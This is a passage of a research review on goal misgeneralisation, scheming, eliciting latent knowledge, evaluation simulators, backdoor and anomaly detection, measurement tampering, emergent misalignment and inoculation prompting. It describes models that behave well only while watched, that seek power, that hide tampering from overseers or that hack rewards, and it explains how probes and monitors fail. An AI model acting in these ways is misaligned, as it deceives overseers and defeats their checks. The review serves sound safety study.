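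The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share at which agents stopped misgeneralising under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
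| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so poor navigation does not explain their failures. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the first world, the agent still went to the corner when 1% of the training mazes, roughly 15,000 in total, had the cheese elsewhere.

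Two other results fit the account of which explanation an agent learns. The agent's input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish conspicuous. When both were included once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares, and extra copies of the dish's position made the agent much more likely to misgeneralise. Longer training also helped a little, as Theorem 1 suggests. In the dish world, with a share of 0.1%, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not achieve what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

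These methods only approximate the adversary in Theorem 2. PLR samples levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates to use for training. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited levels if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but once ACCEL had found a distinguishing level, it could fill its store with variations of it.

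Both methods need a value for the highest possible reward on a level. The researchers compared calculating it exactly with estimating it as the highest reward the agent had ever obtained on that level. With the exact calculation, ACCEL was very robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, including 0.001%. PLR with the estimate was the least robust regret-based combination overall, but in the corner world every combination generalised correctly at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed.

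In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. When a level has ten keys and only three chests, an agent is unlikely to open all the chests by chance. Suppose it has never opened more than one on such a level and now always opens one. Its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened two more. On an ordinary level where it once opened three chests and now averages 2.5, the estimate is 0.5, so the adversary chooses the ordinary level. The same bad estimates probably harmed ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL then makes many variations on the wrongly chosen levels.

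### What the adversary has to know

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that someone can correctly reward the intended behaviour on distinguishing levels. This is easy in a grid world, where the program has the cheese's location. In practice, a reward is most likely to be wrong in rare and unusual situations. If a flawed reward model gives a high score to some bad behaviour, an agent that doesn't behave that way will appear to have high regret. The adversary would then select the situations where the reward is wrong, and training would teach the agent to exploit the errors.

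The adversary must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. When the original mix contained none, neither PLR nor the main version of ACCEL could find any. Another version of ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even then, but only because its edits could move the cheese anywhere. A designer therefore doesn't have to identify the proxy goal in advance, but does have to build a simulator that can vary whatever distinguishes that goal from the intended one.

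Knowing which proxy goals are likely would help with this. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied 108 agents trained to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then had a second round of training, usually with a different object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were largely consistent across pairs, although nothing in training required this. The researchers then used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

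Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse with an agent trained to reach a yellow line. When they offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The two experiments used different objects, so a designer can't assume either feature will always dominate.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for features that were no longer part of the goal. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. A simple mathematical model with 57 adjustable numbers predicted the preferences of 298 agents fairly well from their training histories alone. When fitted only to agents trained in one round, it could also predict the behaviour of agents trained in two. The experiments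 used only mazes, with one network design and one training run per history, and the researchers had a complete list of the features that might matter.

### Performing well in order to be selected

In the maze, going to the corner also reaches the cheese because somebody put the cheese there. Christiano considered a different case, in which a model with an unintended goal performs well because it has worked out that performing well is useful.

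Christiano illustrates this with humans whom aliens breed to solve challenges, letting anyone who solves one have one child. These humans would probably evolve to love solving challenges, but they would care about other things too. If they discovered that their solutions affected the outside world, they might deliberately give a poor one to escape. Training likewise keeps whatever performs well. One model might perform well because it has the intended goal, and another because it has what Christiano calls a "survival instinct" and must perform well to survive. The second model might suddenly behave very differently if its survival stopped depending on its performance.

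If the model has learned a different goal, the distinguishing inputs are situations in which it can serve that goal better by not performing as intended. A sophisticated model might recognise these situations and behave well in all the others, including tests. The adversary in Theorem 2 would also miss this behaviour, because the theorem's guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can produce. If a model can tell simulated situations from real ones, it can have zero regret in every simulation and still misbehave in the real world.

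*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several motives that could produce the same excellent training record. A *fitness-seeker* pursues reward or selection for its own sake. A *schemer* pursues something that selection would later make possible, such as long-term power. A model could also have a patchwork of narrower motives, each rewarded in some part of training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motives that produce almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in later use.

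*The behavioral selection model* cites Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as a model that rarely schemes, but does so in certain contexts for values such as animal welfare. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misalignment of current systems is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, which it considers notably safer than scheming. Neither observation shows that such a motive explains a model's good performance as a whole.

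### Arguments for and against expecting it

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced models will perform well in training in order to gain power later. The basic argument for expecting this is that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a model with any of these goals has a reason to perform well. Far fewer goals lead to good performance directly, so training might easily produce a model that performs well in order to gain power.

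This argument has the same weakness as the counting argument about rules that fit labelled data, because training isn't equally likely to produce every goal. Carlsmith accepts that training might find a simpler goal because there are so many possible ones, but doubts that it would be much simpler. A schemer still needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward to perform well, so only the way it uses those concepts could be simpler.

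Another argument starts from flawed rewards. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward for every test its program passes, and some of the tests are incorrect. An agent that tries to do what the developer wants will fail those tests, while one that pursues reward will pass them. *The behavioral selection model* concludes that the intended motive is at a disadvantage whenever the reward departs from what the developer wants. This argument is more convincing than counting goals because it identifies a pressure that training exerts, but that pressure favours fitness-seekers as much as schemers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that a reward-seeker also has a simple goal and doesn't need the extra reasoning that connects reward to some further aim.

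That extra reasoning is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for comfort. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its long-term goal, and keep checking for opportunities to act on that goal. This takes effort that could have gone into the task, and developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal.

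Scheming may also fail to protect the goal it is meant to serve. Training keeps adjusting a model even when it performs well. A scheming model behaves the same in training whatever its long-term goal, so these adjustments could change that goal. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that a model that only ever pursues reward in training might even lose its original goal and become a reward-seeker.

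The order in which a model acquires its goal and its capabilities also matters. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) notes that training gradually modifies policies that already work, so a model might have roughly the right goal before it can seek influence strategically. Carlsmith adds that until a model understands that it is being trained, the training process works against any goal that lowers its reward. This protection may be brief for language models, which read a great deal about how people train AI before they receive any rewards. It might also fail if a model becomes sophisticated while its goal is still slightly wrong. According to *What failure looks like*, making such a model seek influence a little more could improve its performance as much as correcting the goal would.

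After weighing these and other considerations, Carlsmith gave a subjective estimate of about 25% for the probability of scheming. The estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has had standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks. It includes models that perform well in substantial part to gain power, even if they have other motives.

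Christiano originally replied that selection should continue after training. Each time a model deliberately performs badly, selection favors a model that does what it was trained to do, so an honest model should eventually replace it. This could fail if the training process gets stuck or never produces an honest model. It also assumes that people survive each failure with enough control to correct it. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes influence-seeking systems that remain useful until a conflict, natural disaster or cyberattack makes recovery impossible. Such a system would behave well for as long as people could still select against it.

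## When the unintended explanation is what the judge would say

In the maze experiments, the program that gave out rewards always had the cheese's location. For many tasks, nobody can look up the right answer like this, so the labels come from a judge who can be wrong. Wherever the judge is right, the rules "say what is true" and "say what the judge will mark as true" fit the labels equally well. A model that has learned the second rule is an *evaluation simulator*.

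*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training programs, and every label is right. Developers then use the model on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Suppose one such program searches a sorted list by repeatedly adding two positions and halving the sum. If it stores whole numbers in 32 bits, the sum can become too large to store once the list has more than about a billion entries, and the program fails.

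| Program | Engineer's verdict | Honest model that spots the fault | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on every list | correct | correct | correct |
| Crashes on an empty list | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Fails above a billion entries | correct | faulty | correct |

If the training and test sets contain only the first two kinds of program, both models score 100%. Adding inputs that distinguish the models helped with the stars and moons, but it backfires here because the engineer would label the third program "correct", which counts as an error for the honest model but not for the simulator. To favour the honest model, the developer needs labels that don't depend on the engineer spotting the fault. A colleague could plant faults, for instance, though only of the kinds they know about.

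The errors also occur where they do the most harm, because the engineer needs a second opinion mainly on faults that are hard to see. If developers then train another program to write code that the simulator accepts, the training may favour code with hidden faults, as happened with flawed reward models.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many devices. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the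 camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so in a loose sense it "knows" that the camera no longer shows the room. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a system to report such information when someone asks. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge exactly, but look for clear cases, in which some feature of the computation tracks a fact such as the diamond's location and this tracking improves the predictions.

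An obvious approach is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple situations, where they are confident of the answers, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit this training data equally well.

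A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Both have the same training loss, but when a picture hides the theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator is the same idea, except that the judge need not be human.

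### Which reporter is easier to learn

A preference for simple rules favours the simulator over the translator when the predictor is large enough and its concepts are different enough from ours. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about videos, but the length of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, and these definitions get longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. If a predictor represents a room as atoms, for example, a rule for counting the people in it may be very long. Christiano and colleagues call the search for the right correspondence between the predictor's concepts and ours *ontology identification* and treat it as a central part of the problem.

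Penalising slow reporters looks more promising. A simulator has to work through a person's whole reasoning to answer even one question, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough that simulating a person takes little time. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter can answer some of them, such as what a well-encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a set of questions on which the translator would be reliably faster, and left the idea open.

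"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that wait for the predictor's last stages, since a reporter that simulates the judge needs the finished video. Its counterexample is a skilled thief who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can tell. At the moment of tampering, the predictor can't yet determine whether the theft will happen, but it can already determine that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalised for waiting could answer "safe" at that point.

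Comparing answers across situations might expose a simulator. If two situations are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a simulator reports tampering only in that one. However, a reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent in every way that people can check. Christiano and colleagues argue that this would be easy, but call their argument "very far from watertight". Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a simulator could defeat this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit what a person can see.

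These counterexamples describe networks that could exist, because the aim was to find a training strategy that works in the worst case. They don't show that training would usually produce a simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The three also acknowledge that some people expect training on easy questions to be enough in practice.

Errors in the labels shift the choice towards the simulator, because it can reproduce them. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 more bits to state than the honest rule, and the engineer is predictably wrong about 0.1% of the training programs. The honest rule then uses about 0.0114 more bits per example than the simulator, so by the bit-counting formula the simulator has the shorter total description after about 88,000 examples.

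### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues turned the problem into definitions and theorems. Let Y be the fact that a question asks about, here whether a program is correct, and let D be the agent's answer. The answer is *truthful* if D = Y. It is *honest* if the agent considers no other answer more probable, given what it observes:

P_A(Y = D | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y | observations) for every possible answer y.

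P_A stands for probabilities according to the agent's own picture of the world, which may be wrong. A football referee who trusts the linesmen and repeats their mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly believes the linesmen took bribes and so overrules their correct call.

Developers usually can't observe an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. They can reward true answers, at least to questions they can check, and an agent has the best chance of earning that reward if it gives the answer it thinks most likely. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the honest policies of a capable enough agent are exactly the truthful ones. Their proof uses Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment if it performs nearly as well as possible under every change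 to that environment. If the agent's observations also determine the answer, its best guess will be right.

Correct labels therefore reward honesty during training, but whether the agent stays honest elsewhere depends on what else the labels reward.

### What the theorems prove

The first result, a lemma, applies to any two goals, not just those concerning a judge. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. They call an agent *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it follows a best policy in each. Suppose the two goals call for very different behaviour somewhere outside training, and the training procedure may produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training situations. Then the procedure may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside those situations,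 which is goal misgeneralisation.

The proof resembles the one about the mouse that always goes to the corner. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere still earns the highest possible reward in training, so training may produce it.

The next two theorems apply to judges. In both, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the judge's best guess and 0 otherwise.

According to one theorem, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the judge makes *learnable* mistakes during training. Mistakes are learnable if, for some question and given what the agent observes, the judge's most likely verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true. Suppose an agent has worked out that a program will fail on long lists, and the engineer judging its answers approves 90% of programs with this fault. Answering "faulty" gets an average reward of 0.1 and answering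 "correct" gets 0.9, so an agent that follows the best policy answers "correct" without believing it. If the engineer instead overlooked the fault in 10% of cases at random, "faulty" would get 0.9 and the best policy would be to give that honest answer. With two possible answers, mistakes are learnable only if the engineer is wrong more often than right about some kind of program that the agent can recognise.

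The word "every" depends on requiring the agent to follow a best policy. If programs with this fault make up 0.1% of the training set, an honest agent loses only 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 of its average reward. Real training stops at policies that are nearly best, so it might still produce an honest agent, even though the errors favour the simulator.

The other theorem concerns a judge who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, like the engineer in the code example. It shows that if the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, "give the most likely true answer" and "match the judge's verdict". The lemma applies because these goals have the same best policies in training, where the judge is always right, but different ones where the judge makes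 mistakes.

### How far the theorems reach

If the judge is perfect, the theorem's premise is that training may produce any agent that does perfectly in training. The proof shows that the simulator is such an agent, so training may produce it. The honest agent also does perfectly in training, and the theorem gives no probability that training will produce either one.

Actual training isn't indifferent, because simplicity bias makes some of the agents that fit much more likely than others. Friedl and colleagues partly allow for this by including the phrase "for all the developers know" in their definition of indifference. On that reading, training can strongly favour one agent and still count as indifferent if the developers can't tell which one. Developers are roughly in that position now, because the arguments about the vault conflict. The theorem then limits how sure developers can be,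 and has no bearing on how often honest training succeeds.

The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that no training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone. Two developers could use the same labels and rewards, but one could start from a network that learns the honest rule far more easily. If that developer could establish that training would never produce the simulator, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply to it. Nobody has shown how to establish this for a modern network.

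Friedl and colleagues list several limits in their work. They consider only questions about the value of a variable, so their definitions don't cover questions about what causes what. They assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and understand each question in the same way, which sets aside the mismatch of concepts that Christiano and colleagues considered central. They also assume that the judge has a correct picture of the world, which they call overly optimistic. The theorem about learnable mistakes further requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except the agent's reward, which fits a model that labels code but not a vault controller that can tamper with cameras.

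*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) accepts that a model may predict its judge and proposes changing which judge it predicts. During training, developers vary the quality of the oversight and tell the model which quality applies. When they use the model, they ask for the answer that an ideal judge would accept. However, the training data don't settle what "ideal" means, because a judge who is never wrong and one who is slightly more careful than the best judge in training would both continue the pattern of improving oversight.

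### Looking for the answer inside the model

Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. If this activity differs between faulty and sound programs even when the model answers "correct" for both, a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, might identify the faulty ones.

There is good evidence that the information is often present. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" language models, trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Probes could recover the correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. They recovered the word both from the model's text alone and by analysing its internal activity.

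Alibaba's Qwen3 models are a less artificial case. Their training taught them to conceal facts about sensitive topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that the most effective ways to bring out these facts were writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, putting sample questions and answers in the prompt, and training it further to be honest. For detecting false answers, having a language model classify each answer worked almost as well as the paper's upper bound, and probes did about as well with less computation.

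In each of these cases, the researchers knew the right answer and could see which method found it. The models had also learned the information before, or separately from, the training that taught them to hide it. A model that learned about code mainly from an engineer's verdicts might not represent what the engineer misses in a way that is as easy to find.

### Detecting an unusual route to an answer

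A developer can look for signs that a model reached its answer in an unusual way, instead of searching for the truth. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like "Bob". They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy "Alice" questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out "Bob" cases among hard questions. The earlier version of this task used only two names, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. They therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested on names the detectors hadn't seen.

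They measured success by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen "Bob" case looks more unusual than a randomly chosen "Alice" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best detector averaged 0.94 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. It had access to unlabelled test questions, which makes the task easier. For Llama, the average was below 0.8 on every kind of question except arithmetic, and often close to 0.5. No detector worked for every model and task.

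*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) got better results with a method that doesn't compare internal activity directly. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how they affect the model's loss on its own answer to a new input. If that loss rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples, the same mechanism probably produced both. On language models with *backdoors* (hidden behaviours that an attacker has tied to a trigger), its AUROC was consistently above 0.98, even when the attacker had disguised the internal activity.

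The models in both experiments have two ways of answering, one normal and one planted, but an evaluation simulator might have only one. It predicts the engineer's verdict both on the easy programs in the trusted set and on a program with a hidden fault, so a detector of unusual mechanisms may have nothing to flag. The approach suits the vault's predictor better, because there the camera shows the usual picture of a diamond for an unusual reason.

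### Tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built data sets in which the labels come from measurements that can be tampered with. One is a Python version of the vault. Each example is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a list that initially contains a diamond, and three measurements check whether the diamond still appears to be there. A program can pass a check even when the diamond is gone, for instance by redefining the function that prints the vault's contents so that it always prints "Diamond".

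A second data set resembles the engineer's problem. Its measurements are the results of five to ten tests, and the question is whether the program is actually correct. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might instead double the first. It would pass tests with 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 but fail on almost everything else.

The researchers gave their methods reliable labels only for a restricted, easy set of examples, and tested whether the methods could separate real successes from fake ones among harder examples. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault. One of them compared the model's average internal activity on harder examples that passed every measurement with its average on those that failed at least one. It removed the direction in which the two averages differed, then trained a probe on what was left. On the programs with tests, none of the methods closed much of the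 gap between the simple baselines and a classifier trained on true labels. The model used for the programs had 2 billion parameters and predicted test results poorly, so this failure is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### Recovering the truth without labels

For questions that nobody can judge, developers would have to find the truth without correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a logically consistent set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. On a task where the model was much better than people, the method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on true labels, while human labellers averaged an estimated 60%. The method failed on a deliberately impossible task, where the "better" poems were those that mentioned the sun, because nothing would lead a model to pick out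 that feature.

A language model is likely to pick out the feature of truth, but also the feature of what a particular person would say. Like true answers, a judge's verdicts can be consistent and easy to predict from one another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on data where a feature like this competed with truth. Some methods used no labels. Others trained a probe on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to a harder one.

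In one test, the methods had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt included a character's agreement with one solution, picked at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more conspicuous to the model. In another test, the statements came from a fact-checking website, and each had a political leaning unrelated to whether it was true. When the prompt specified factual correctness, nearly every method's labels still matched the political leaning better than the truth.

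They also tested whether the methods could distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they would be in real use. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Every other method scored 0.75 or less. Combining several probes, or mixing the two kinds of method, helped in some tests but not reliably.

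Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because their test examples had known answers. They point out that a developer might use such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. That developer would have no known answers to check the method against, and might not learn that it had failed until the consequences were catastrophic.

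## How fine-tuned language models learn more than their examples say

Most of the models in earlier sections learned one task from scratch. Developers of language models usually start with a finished model and train it further on a comparatively small set of examples, a process called *fine-tuning*. They might use a few thousand examples to teach it a company's writing style or the answers to medical questions.

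Before fine-tuning, training on an enormous amount of human writing has already enabled a language model to imitate a careless student, a loyal employee or a swindler. A small set of fine-tuning examples may fit several of these characters equally well, even though the characters would behave very differently in other contexts. Fine-tuning can therefore change how the model behaves in situations that the examples don't cover.

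### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code with a security hole it doesn't mention. The fine-tuned model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

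How often the effect appeared depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it.

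Betley's team also fine-tuned models on insecure code that the users had requested for educational purposes. They found no emergent misalignment in these models. The table shows why the request matters by listing four rules that a model might follow and what each would produce.

| Rule | Ordinary programming task | Request for insecure code for a lesson | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put holes in code, help with everything else | insecure code | insecure code | helpful answer |
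| Be careless about everything | insecure code | insecure code | sloppy answer |
| Harm users without telling them | insecure code | insecure code | harmful answer |
| Do what the user wants | secure code | insecure code | helpful answer |

The top three rules all fit the original examples, which contained none of the unrelated questions needed to tell these rules apart. The bottom rule is roughly what GPT-4o followed before fine-tuning. It fits the educational examples but not the original ones, so only training on the original ones moves the model away from it.

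This comparison is the best evidence that the model learned an explanation of its examples, not just a habit of writing bad code. Both sets of examples taught the models to write insecure code, but they differed in what the code implied about the assistant's motives. If learning to write insecure code were enough to damage a model's general behaviour, the damage should have appeared with both sets, but it appeared with only one.

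A Bayesian learner would react similarly to the two sets. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one that the assistant is helpful rather than malicious. Suppose also that a helpful assistant accidentally leaves a security hole in 1% of its programs, while a malicious one puts a hole in 90%. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of malice by 90, so after four programs the odds are about 66 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. If the users asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would hardly change. The analogy is loose, because GPT-4o still gave normal answers to most questions after thousands of examples.

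Schreiber and Goldstein found another hint that motive matters when they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a broader test of alignment. They suggest that the model may treat an undisclosed security hole as closer to deception than to general misbehaviour. But the tests use different questions, so the gap between the figures is only weak evidence for this.

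Dubiński and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational examples and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a stated educational purpose. Giving an innocent reason in the training prompts may therefore have limited where the model misbehaves without fully preventing misbehavior.

### Why the lesson is so broad

A rule that limited the harm to code would have fitted the insecure examples just as well. One possible reason that models learn a broader rule is that it has a shorter description. A model that can already imitate a malicious character may need only a small change to act like one everywhere, while acting maliciously only in code requires an extra condition. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related possibility, that a broad change is a more "stable" solution.

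Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They then had each model finish neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

The researchers also tested copies of the models saved at intervals during the roughly 40 steps of training. In the runs that led to misalignment, the last saved copy that was not significantly misaligned had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level by step 8 and deteriorated sharply afterwards. If the broad lesson were easier to learn, it should have appeared at least as early as the narrow one. But a small early shift in the model's character might have been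 too weak to detect.

Seven of the 12 models showed no emergent misalignment in either of their training runs, three showed it in one run, and two showed it in both. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be more susceptible.

Adding good examples to the training data narrows the conditions under which a model misbehaves, but ordinary tests can miss the conditions that remain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, to format the answer as a Python string, the rate on the same questions rose to 25.0%. With the same prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure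 code still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest of which were safe. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The safe recipes had ruled out the explanation that the assistant is always malicious, but not that it is malicious whenever fish come up. Training meant to repair a model can also leave it misaligned in some contexts. Models that had learned from insecure code could still misbehave when a prompt resembled code, even after further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

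### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If an innocent reason for bad examples can limit what a model learns from them, developers can supply one deliberately. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training examples that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour, then omit the instruction when people use the model. Two groups published papers on the method in October 2025.

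Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in all capital letters. The model then wrote this way in other conversations too. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

They propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 95% with it. As with a classifier's confidence, the size of the push on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 minus this probability. The instruction therefore reduces the push towards Spanish by a factor of about 20, from 0.999 to 0.05. It doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals should stay about the same. In practice, though, GPT-4.1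 learned to use capitals less reliably with the instruction than without it.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. With GPT-4.1, the same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", worked whether the training data was insecure code, answers that exploit a flawed scoring rule, or harmless answers that express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats all three as signs of ill intent, and that the instruction accounts for this intent, so the assistant's general character needn't change. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so they had learned the narrow task.

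The meaning of the instruction mattered. An instruction that described a model whose code often contains subtle errors worked well, but a nearly identical one that did not mention the errors failed to work well. In another test, the researchers first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model "You are Bob" then worked about as well as telling it directly to speak Spanish. The same procedure with Alice, an assistant who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

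In the other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put the request to misbehave in the user's message. They hypothesize that a model trained to misbehave on request doesn't learn to misbehave unasked. One of their four experiments involved a shortcut like those image classifiers learn. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. In the test data, the link was reversed. Training with an instruction to score reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions about food or shoe size worked much less well, so the developer needs to know what the shortcut is.

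Wichers and colleagues also tested whether instructions worked better if they more strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 both for flattery and for programs written only to pass a known test. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* adds that a model must stop agreeing with a user's false claim and also give the right answer. On a version of the task designed to prevent shortcuts, the method rarely produced a genuine correction.

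### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

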